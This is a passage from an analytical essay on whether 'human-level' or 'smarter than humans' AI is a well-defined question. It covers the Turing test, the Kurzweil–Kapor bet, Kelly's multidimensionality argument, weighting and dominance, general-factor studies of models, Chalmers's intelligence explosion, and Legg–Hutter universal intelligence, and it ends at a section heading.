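Chen, Belkin and colleagues extend that reply in the Nature article in which they say human-level intelligence has arrived. (Their colleague Leon Bergen, a linguist, is not the Benjamin Bergen who worked on the experiments.) They sort their evidence into three tiers and name only the lowest after Turing's game. They also rely on the second tier, which includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems.

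The four argue mainly that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge people's, by what they say and do. They define general intelligence as breadth, meaning ability in many domains, together with depth, meaning strong performance within them. We say that individual people have it although nobody knows everything or does every kind of mental work well. The four don't think making things up disqualifies models, since people have false memories. They don't think lacking a body does either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and no one thought him less intelligent for it. According to Johnson, they also complain that companies have confused the subject by demanding perfect reliability or profit, which we don't require before calling a person intelligent.

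This is a good answer to someone who keeps raising the standard only for machines, but it is less good at showing that the same evidence supports the same conclusion about people and machines. If a woman solves PhD-level problems, we can safely assume that she can also count the chairs in a room and remember on Thursday what we told her on Monday, because these abilities tend to come together in people. They may not come together in a machine whose abilities are uneven, and in that case we can infer less from a gold medal about what else the machine can do.

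The philosopher P. D. Magnus goes further and objects to the question. In *Turing cycles* he complains that the four slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which brings to mind science-fiction robots like C-3PO and is often used to mean superintelligence, which the four treat as a separate idea. He thinks a century of intelligence testing has tempted people to treat intelligence as one thing, when "human-level intelligence" is a tangle of related abilities. The answer to the question in the Nature article's title may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another.

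Magnus is probably right that intelligence is a tangle of abilities, but if machines had caught up with the typical person on every one of them, the answer would be yes however one weighed them. His objection works only if machines still lack some abilities that matter, and he doesn't say which. The voice experiment suggests one candidate, holding a natural spoken conversation, but Chen and his co-authors could reply that many intelligent people can't do that either.

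Alfredo Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison for another reason. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, he says that the four treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their outputs. He thinks only the human mind is one. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. We do know how language models work, he argues, because engineers built them to predict the next token, or fragment of text. He thinks that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so he sees no need to add intelligence to the explanation. In his view, to establish artificial general intelligence, one would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

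This requirement is odd because a computer's mechanism produces everything it does, so a machine could meet the standard only while its makers failed to understand it. A complete theory of the brain would presumably not show that people had been unintelligent all along. It is also doubtful that "it predicts the next token" explains much. Leon Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says that the people who built these systems don't understand why they succeeded. In 1950, Turing already wanted his game to admit machines whose operation their constructors could not satisfactorily describe.

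Neither Vannacci nor Magnus disputes any of the test scores, though, so another experiment like the ones in San Diego and Finland wouldn't give either of them a reason to change his mind.

### The bet for 2029

People who object only that five minutes is too short are easier to satisfy. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

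Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, one computer and three people whom the judges don't know. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of questioning in all. The candidates may invent life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
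- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

A committee chooses the judges and the human candidates and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or appoint someone, and the third member is supposed to hold a middle position. The rules define a human as a biological person whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, including by "the use of an external computer". This keeps the human standard where it was in 2001. The rule presumably forbids such help only during the interview, since a strict reading might make it hard to find anyone eligible by 2029.

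These rules are much stricter than Turing's five-minute test, but they use only three judges. In the one-partner experiment of 2024, interrogators recognised real people as human only 67% of the time. If three independent judges did no better than that, a real person would fail the first condition about one time in four. The rules require at least three trials per session, which helps, but they don't specify how many the computer has to win.

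No official session seems to have taken place yet, so the San Diego results don't settle the bet. Kurzweil himself was unconvinced when the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014. He posted a transcript of his own conversation with it and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. On Barnett's Metaculus question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), forecasters have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

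If Kurzweil does win, Kapor's side will have to pay, because both men agreed in advance on what would count, but their agreement binds nobody else. The rules describe the test as a way of determining "human-level intelligence in a machine". Magnus and Vannacci refuse to infer that from passing the test, and a two-hour interview gives them no more reason to do so than a five-minute one. A critic who wants a longer test or better judges can say so beforehand and then accept the result. But someone who wouldn't accept any conversation as evidence of intelligence is disputing whether Turing's question can replace the original, and test results have no bearing on that dispute.

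## Kevin Kelly's argument that "smarter than humans" means nothing

In April 2017, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had already made a blunter version of Magnus's point that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities. His essay in the magazine, *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), argued that the superhuman AI people feared was a myth. It named five assumptions behind the fear and answered each with what Kelly called a heresy. The first was that "intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept". If that is true, nobody can date the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, because nothing would count as surpassing it.

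Kelly wrote that technical people tend to draw intelligence as Nick Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*, as a line that runs from a small animal up to a genius, like loudness in decibels. If intelligence were a line, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla along it, but Kelly saw no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, although it is dim in other ways. Machines' abilities were already just as uneven. A calculator was far better than people at arithmetic, and a search engine could store every word on six billion web pages. Kelly expected AI to be different from us rather than smarter, and suggested thinking of AIs as "artificial aliens".

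He also compared the line to the old ladder of evolution, with fish near the bottom and people at the top. He pointed out that every living species has an equally long ancestry, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are. This doesn't help his argument much, because equally evolved species can still be ranked on a single trait, as cheetahs and snails can be on speed.

### The missing premise

Kelly's argument seems to go like this:

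1. Intelligence consists of many abilities.
2. One mind can be ahead on some of them and behind on others, as squirrels and people are.
3. In such a case, no fact settles which mind is smarter.
4. Therefore "smarter than" is meaningless.

The first two steps are hard to deny, and the third is at least defensible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Even if we can't rank some pairs of minds, we may still be able to rank others. Kelly would also need the premise that a comparison can't rank any pair unless it ranks every pair, and he gives no reason to believe that.

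*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes this point with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and several other skills. The blogger still has no doubt about being a worse player than every center fielder in the major leagues, because each of them is far better at every skill.

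The blogger is describing dominance, which means being at least as good on every ability being compared and better on at least one. Dominance doesn't require a common scale or agreement about which abilities matter most, so an AI that dominated people would be smarter than them no matter how one weighted the abilities.

Kelly himself relies on a meaning of "smarter than humans" when he predicts that AI will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". Somebody could prove him wrong by building such an entity, so the phrase has at least one clear meaning. His real claim is that no machine will ever be smarter than us in that sense.

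He supports this prediction with history. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. He also argues from engineering trade-offs that a general-purpose mind would do many things passably and none very well. But trade-offs show at most that a general-purpose machine will lose to specialised machines. It could lose to a chess engine at chess and to a calculator at arithmetic and still beat every person at both.

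One of the blog's readers raised a stronger objection, asking whether we understand intelligence as well as we understand center fielding, whose component skills we know and can measure fairly objectively. Whether one mind dominates another depends on the list of abilities, and a longer list makes dominance harder. For example, a mother doesn't dominate her six-year-old if the list includes naming all the characters in the child's favourite cartoon.

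### An invented example

Some made-up numbers help to show how much depends on the weights. Suppose that human level is 100 on each of three abilities, A, B and C. AI passes 100 on A in 2024, on B in 2028 and on C in 2034. Its score rises by 20 points a year on A, 10 on B and 5 on C. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights, AI's weighted average passes 100 at

*t* = (20*a* × 2024 + 10*b* × 2028 + 5*c* × 2034) / (20*a* + 10*b* + 5*c*)

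| Rule for comparing AI with people (invented example) | Date |
|---|---|
| Average with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 2025.1 |
| Average with equal weights | 2026.6 |
| Ahead on most of the abilities | 2028 |
| Average with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 | 2029.7 |
| Ahead on every ability | 2034 |
| Any average, if no score can exceed 100 | 2034 |

With equal weights, AI passes people in the middle of 2026. It then scores 151 on A but only 86 on B and 63 on C, so a big lead on one ability makes up for serious weaknesses on the others. This is two years earlier than the average of the three dates because AI's lead on A grows so quickly.

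Capping the scores at 100 prevents this. A lead on A then can't make up for a deficit elsewhere, and any average that gives C some weight reaches 100 only in 2034, when AI catches up on C. A capped average can't exceed 100, so it gives the date when AI equals people rather than surpasses them. Anyone who designs a scoring scheme for people and machines has to decide whether to cap the scores, and in this example that decision matters more than most choices of weights.

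In the example, AI has not surpassed people on any reading before 2024, and it has on every reading after 2034. In between, the answer depends on the weights, so Kelly's argument holds only for those ten years. CITP's blogger similarly concludes that real machines will surpass us in more and more dimensions over time, not all at once.

Small disagreements about the weights have little effect on the date. Starting from equal weights, moving a tenth of the total weight from A to C delays the date by about ten months. The question passes the stability test in that respect, and only people with very different priorities will get answers many years apart.

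### True on every exact reading

Supervaluation, a philosophical account of vague words, fits this example well. It counts a sentence as true if it is true on every permissible exact reading of its vague words, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. Hans Kamp used the idea in 1975 to explain comparisons such as "healthier than". In *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2023), D'Ambrosio and Hedden develop a version for words like "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", where each exact reading includes a rule for combining the dimensions. They call a sentence determinately true when it is true under every permissible rule, but they don't commit to the view that truth itself requires this.

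In the invented example, "AI has surpassed people" is false in 2023, true in 2035, and neither true nor false in 2027. Oddly, "AI surpasses people at some time between 2024 and 2034" is true, because it is true on every reading, even though no date in those years is the correct one. The question therefore meets the existence condition but fails the uniqueness condition.

Kamp's own version gives a different result. On his account, one person is at least as healthy as another only if the first is healthy on every exact reading of "healthy" on which the second is. In the example, this makes "AI is at least as intelligent as people" false until 2034, when it becomes true on the last reading. The question then has a single correct answer, the date of dominance. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think such a strict rule leaves far too many pairs unranked. Under it, someone brilliant at nine things and slightly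 below average at a tenth would not count as more intelligent than someone average at all ten.

They prefer to say that one of the two is at least as intelligent as the other, though it may be indeterminate which. On their view, disagreement about weights is a kind of vagueness, so the marathon runner and the weightlifter are a vague case like the bald man. Still, the exact readings of "bald" lie close together, while AI may satisfy different readings of "smarter than humans" a decade apart.

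### Who chooses the weights

Supervaluation doesn't determine which readings are admissible. D'Ambrosio and Hedden leave this to context, which often works. A hospital that says one patient is healthier than another usually has a purpose in mind, which rules out silly ways of weighting the different aspects of health. But a forecaster who asks when AI will surpass human intelligence seldom mentions a purpose, and an employer of translators would rule out quite different readings from a maker of household robots.

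Even partial agreement about the weights can make the date much less indeterminate. If everyone accepted that each of the three abilities deserves at least a fifth of the weight, the averages in the example would pass 100 between 2025.2 and 2028.2, a range of three years instead of ten. But if someone added a fourth ability on which AI never catches up, and judging by that ability alone counted as a permissible reading, AI would never determinately surpass people.

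### Whether the units can be compared

The example assumes that a point on A is worth the same as a point on C. Suppose the writers of the test for C had spread the same performances over a wider range, so that each old point became four. Human level would still be 100 and AI would still reach it in 2034, but the equal-weights date would move from 2026.6 to 2028.8, even though nobody's abilities had changed. The size of a point on a real test depends on how many easy and hard questions its writers happened to include.

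Kelly's case would be stronger if it rested on this problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' preferences, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply it to dimensions instead of voters. Suppose that we can only rank minds on each ability, and can't compare the size of a lead on one ability with the size of a lead on another. We want a rule for ranking minds overall that meets these conditions:

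- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- A mind that is ahead on every ability is ahead overall.
- The order of two minds depends only on how those two perform.
- No single ability always decides the result.
- The overall ranking covers every pair and never goes in a circle.

Arrow's theorem implies that no such rule exists when there are three or more minds to rank, such as people, this year's AI and next year's AI. For example, if one mind ranks above another when it is better at most abilities, X can rank above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

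People use words like "intelligent" without much trouble, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it more likely that we can roughly compare some leads across dimensions than that such words are incoherent. This seems right. Most people would agree that a huge lead in mathematics outweighs a tiny deficit in spelling, even if they couldn't put a number on either. But rough comparisons allow many different weights, so they make the question coherent but leave it vague.

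One could instead multiply the scores. Stretching a scale then makes no difference, provided that zero stays where it is. In the example, multiplying with equal weights gives 2027.2. Multiplying only makes sense if zero means a complete absence of the ability. Test scores seldom meet that requirement, since someone who gets no marks on a mathematics exam may still be able to count. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* deals with concepts whose dimensions may need different types of scale. For example, the number of digits a person can repeat has a natural zero and unit, while judges of poetry may only be able to say which poem is better.

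Dominance avoids all of these difficulties, because one only has to know who is ahead on each ability.

### Do the abilities go together?

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that can handle every possible combination of scores. D'Ambrosio and Hedden mention that one might drop this requirement for "intelligent", because hardly anyone combines superb verbal intelligence with terrible spatial reasoning. They add that weaker requirements still lead to similar impossibility results, but their observation about people is important.

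In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general factor, *g*, was responsible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. In one study, estimates of *g* from quite different sets of tests correlated above 0.95 with one another. So for people, it hardly matters which broad set of tests one picks. Critics of *g* have argued that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests. Whether or not *g* is a real thing in the brain, the pattern is a good reply to anyone who uses Kelly's argument to deny that one person can be smarter than another.

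Among AI models too, those that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Krakauer analysed the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. An earlier study of 591 models found that one factor accounted for about 66%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports average correlations between benchmarks of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies.

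The general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 onward, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The 64% figure comes from four models, and he warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

However strong these correlations are, we can't infer from them when AI surpasses people. In the invented example, AI's scores on A, B and C all rise in a straight line, so across models from different years the three scores are perfectly correlated and one factor explains 100% of the variation. Yet AI's first and last crossings of human level are ten years apart. Krakauer points out that the real correlations are partly of this kind, because early models were bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. Longer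 arms go with longer legs among people, and presumably among gibbons, but we can't infer that a person with longer legs than a gibbon also has longer arms.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) compared people and models directly in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, in which the task is to complete a three-by-three grid of patterns. People get about 81% right when the patterns are pictures, according to an earlier study, but they got only 43 or 44% right when the patterns were strings of characters. The models, by contrast, did better with text than with pictures.

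In another test, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes known to be empty. People sometimes forgot where they had looked, and scored 0.98 out of 1 once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, but several still did terribly when they had to work from images. In one comparison, GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also got a text description. The human groups had only nine to eleven members and newer models have since come out, so the exact scores don't matter much. But on text, the best models matched or beat people on all three tests. Who is better at abstract reasoning may therefore depend on whether the puzzle uses shapes or letters, a distinction few people who ask about human intelligence have considered.

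### Uneven profiles

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Since he says "most" twice, his definition allows for plenty of weaknesses. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or what he calls Jagged AGI.

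Mollick gave the model jobs from very different fields. It turned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, with no public instructions to follow, and wrote six games for it. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments and planned a business that would tell sales reps which parks and water projects cities were about to fund. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. The model also designed and wrote a study of what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Mollick judged the study better than he would expect from second-year PhD students.

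This counts against Kelly's Swiss army knife analogy, because one system did all of these things better than passably. But its abilities are still uneven. The study ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. When Mollick asked for a website about a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed such problems within minutes once they were pointed out, but it hadn't identified them itself.

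Mollick's evidence is one expert's impression of one model, and he admits that he can't always tell the model's bad taste from a user's bad instructions. Still, the weaknesses he describes are of a new kind. Earlier weaknesses were whole subjects, such as arithmetic, that one could list and test separately. Knowing what to leave out is part of writing a paper, designing a website and planning a business, and it is harder to score than any of them.

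Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how well it performs. He points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate (Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, 2026). He thinks that AGI arrived with language models, and that many people now use the term to mean superhuman intelligence instead. This distinction resolves some disagreements about dates, because two people can agree about what every system can do and still date "AGI" differently if one means generality and the other means performance. It doesn't answer Kelly's argument, because a general system performs at a different level on each ability.

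Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, says that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He expected machines to pass it, since nothing suggests that people are the most intelligent things possible. But an arbitrary point can be well defined, just as a child grows past one metre on a particular day even though nothing special happens then. Goertzel's remark is a reason to care less about the date, and perhaps to watch for things that would make a practical difference, such as a machine that can do a particular job.

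### Superintelligence as near-dominance

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. He wrote that companies and the scientific community don't qualify because they aren't intellects and do many things worse than one person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. So Bostrom, whose graph Kelly criticised, had already required a superintelligence to be a single entity that surpasses humans in almost every field.

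The word "practically" lets Bostrom's definition allow a few trivial exceptions, such as the six-year-old's cartoon characters. But he doesn't say how many exceptions he would allow or how to count fields, so the definition is still vague. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard in *Superintelligent*. He requires a superintelligence to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or impossible to improve on, in every cognitive domain. The second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can't beat a careful human.

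Definitions like these refute the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but they give a late date. If "much smarter" meant a score of 150 on every ability, AI in the invented example would become superintelligent in 2044, ten years after it dominated people and nearly twenty after it passed them on the most favourable average. Most people who ask when AI will surpass human intelligence are probably asking about an earlier milestone.

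### Chalmers's argument without a single scale

The philosopher David Chalmers noticed the problem seven years before Kelly's essay. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) examines I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smarter than people would design still smarter machines, and so on. Chalmers first argues in terms of AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and admits that these terms make sense only if intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He then reconstructs the argument without that assumption.

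The new version needs only particular capacities. Let *G* be a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Let *H* be some capacity we care about, and suppose that large enough increases in *G* always bring some increase in *H*. If people can build a system with more *G* than they have, that system can build one with even more. Both *G* and *H* will then explode, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops the process. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for *G* and some specific reasoning ability for *H*.

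This is a strong reply to Kelly, whose main purpose was to show that fears of superhuman AI rest on a myth. An AI could be bad at judging poetry and at remembering where acorns are buried and still start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at designing AI. Whether that would happen is an empirical matter. Chalmers says that capacities that go together in people may not go together in machines, and that returns may diminish, so that a 10% improvement in one generation leads to only a 5% improvement in the next.

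Kelly has a better objection to Chalmers than the one about dimensions. He rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Even if physicists became a thousand times smarter, he says, they would learn nothing new without a collider, and experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells themselves. If he is right, *G* could grow very fast while an *H* such as curing diseases grew slowly. Whether he is right is a factual question, and both sides can argue about it without assuming a single scale of intelligence.

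Chalmers's argument also leaves open when AI will surpass human intelligence. It replaces that question with a narrower one that is easier to make precise, namely when AI will be better than people at designing AI.

### Can "matching human abilities" be defined?

In *Are people smarter than machines?* (2020), Maguire, Moser and Maguire reach a conclusion like Kelly's by a different argument. They say a machine *simulates* a human ability if it imitates that ability with some finite degree of success, and *emulates* it if it matches or exceeds human capacity. They think simulation is a useful idea but emulation is not well defined.

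Their clearest argument is a short proof that no finite set of questions can establish what a box will do in every case. Suppose an observer asks a box to multiply any finite number of pairs of numbers, and every answer is right. Another box could give the same answers except for a wrong one on a pair the observer didn't ask about. The observer would have had exactly the same conversation with that box and wrongly concluded that it always multiplies correctly.

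The proof is correct, but it would also show that no teacher can find out whether a pupil can multiply. Maguire and colleagues accept that a good exam can make a teacher very confident. Their proof rules out certainty, but that doesn't make the question ill defined, because one of the boxes multiplies correctly whether or not anyone can prove it. To surpass people, a machine only has to make fewer mistakes than they do. If it gets 1,000 randomly chosen questions right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, and we can compare that with the human rate.

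They also make arguments about computation. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued from related results that people can see truths that a given machine can't reach. Maguire and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out human abilities beyond computation or even describe them formally. But if such abilities let people do things that machines can't, tests may reveal the difference. A comparison of performance can ignore any abilities that don't affect it.

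Maguire and colleagues also argue that machines can't surpass humanity as a whole, which is much harder to surpass than any individual. The program AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessor, AlphaGo, by 100 games to 0, and they infer that humanity must have known something about Go that AlphaGo didn't. But the designers could know how to build a better player without being better players themselves, just as a breeder can produce faster horses without being able to outrun them.

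Their lists of useful and useless questions are more convincing than the proof. They accept the question of whether chess programs play better than any human, and answer yes, citing a program rated about 450 points above the best human player. But they call it useless to ask whether machines are as good as "humans" at chess. Similarly, they accept the question of whether machines translate better than the average bilingual person, but not whether machines translate better than humans. They have a good reason in the case of translation, because human readers as a group decide what counts as correct. A machine could translate better than every individual translator, but it could hardly be right about ordinary English usage if all English speakers disagreed with it. The same presumably applies to telling jokes and comforting people, but not to chess, where the rules determine who won.

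## Two scales meant to measure people and machines together

Kelly's argument would be much weaker if someone could justify one way of weighting the abilities. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid favouring any species by deriving the weights from the theory of computation. Eighteen years later, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety took its list of abilities from the tests psychologists give people. If either scale works, "When will AI surpass human intelligence?" becomes a question about when an AI's score will exceed a human's.

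### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, after each action. In the paper's simplest example, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and guess differently. The same form can describe chess, an exam or a day's work.

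Their measure adds up an agent's results in every environment:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, described as a rule that gives its next action (or the probability of each action) after everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
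- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about a millionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

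There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would be marked wrong. With these weights, an agent that tries simple explanations first will do well on average.

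*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but objects to the use of Occam's razor. The objection seems fair, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones when scoring an agent requires a further argument.

Υ is a single real number, so for any two agents, either one scores higher or they tie. Kelly's octopus, parrot and gorilla would each have a rank. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would come near the bottom because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter show that it would rank below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. AIXI ranks at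 the top. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### No human has a score

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable". A long calculation can approach the right value, but in general nobody can tell how close it is.

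This wouldn't make the question ill posed, since a quantity can have a definite value that nobody knows. But to date when AI surpasses people, we also need a human score, and Legg and Hutter don't have one. They expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments but find it hard to say what would happen in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. They also wonder whether people would score all that high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. If they wouldn't, AI surpassed human intelligence by this measure before 2007.

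### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. Legg and Hutter point out that this dependence is limited. Any such computer can run programs written for any other if it first gets a translator, so switching machines changes *K* by at most the length of the translator. But an environment's weight has *K* in the exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

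An invented example with two environments shows how changing the machine can reverse a ranking. On machine U, the shortest program for a maze has 5 bits and the shortest program for a card game has 8. Agent P earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent Q earns 0.3 and 0.9. P's score is 0.9/32 + 0.2/256, or about 0.029, and Q's is about 0.013. If the two lengths are swapped on machine V, P's score falls to about 0.010 and Q's rises to about 0.029, even though both agents behave as before.

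Legg and Hutter admitted that the order of two agents could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved how severe the effect could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They used a slightly different version of the measure, which discounts later rewards so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a total of 1.

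Their main trick is an environment in which the first action decides everything. One action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and another leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, however cleverly it behaves elsewhere. Leike and Hutter proved three things with constructions of this kind:

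- For any AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to 0 although other agents score close to 1.
- An AIXI that bases its own expectations on a badly chosen machine can come close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary one.
- Any agent that a computer can run comes close to the top score on some machine, even one that does nothing.

The second result is about an agent that starts out almost certain that it will go to hell if it breaks an arbitrary rule. It never breaks the rule, so it never finds out that there is no punishment. An agent that only makes predictions is safer, because it sees the right answer each time, whatever it guessed. Leike and Hutter note that the choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors to such an agent's predictions.

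Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and their proofs don't show that two ordinary programming languages would disagree about whether a person is more intelligent than a chess program. But nobody has managed to define a natural machine. One could, for example, require a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Hutter, who helped invent both AIXI and the measure, concluded with Leike that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

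Dominance needs no weights, but the same paper also limits its use. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other when the comparison covers all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever for its choice at that moment and gives the other nothing. AI can therefore dominate people only on a shorter list of abilities, which someone has to choose.

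### A test that people can take

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test based on similar mathematics that could be given in practice to a person, an ape or a machine. It had to work for subjects of any intelligence and speed, and give a rough score whenever the examiner stopped it. They called this an "anytime" test.

They objected to more than the impossibility of calculating *K*. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, they estimated, the sixteen or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, and a genius who was clumsy at simple things would score badly. They proposed several changes:

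- Complexity includes running time. They add the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program, so a 10-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a complexity of about 20. Unlike *K*, this can be calculated.
- The test adapts to the examinee, as some computerised exams do, so that a clever one soon gets harder environments.
- The environments are balanced, which means that random behaviour earns nothing on average, and they never trap the examinee in permanent reward or punishment. This excludes the heavens and hells in Leike and Hutter's proofs.

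Hernández-Orallo had earlier designed a paper version, the C-test, which asked people to continue letter series whose complexity had been measured. One of the easier series is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because it alternates between two series, one running backwards from a and the other skipping every second letter. People's scores on the C-test agreed closely with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But by then a fairly simple program had scored reasonably well on IQ tests, so Hernández-Orallo no longer thought that such series could measure intelligence in general.

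In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried out a simplified interactive version. Twenty university staff and PhD students moved between coloured squares on a screen. Two other figures, which the experimenters called Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern and left rewards and penalties behind them. Both were shown as neutral symbols, so the players had to work out which was which. The machine player was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. It played the same seven games, 350 moves in all.

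Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experimenters had tuned the algorithm by trying 400 combinations of settings, and the environments were simpler than the theory required. The experimenters concluded that the result didn't represent the real difference in intelligence between people and Q-learning, which they did not consider very intelligent.

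They were surely right, but to reject the result they needed some other idea of who was more intelligent. It is normal to check a new instrument like this. The first thermometers would have been useless if they had shown boiling water to be colder than ice. People came to trust thermometers over their own skin because well-made thermometers gave matching readings. But Leike and Hutter showed that different versions of universal intelligence need not give matching results. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed to repair the test with environments that gave more weight to social skills and to building on earlier knowledge. Those may well be better weights, but they come from an opinion about what intelligence is for, and the mathematics was meant to replace such opinions.

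### Ten abilities at 10% each

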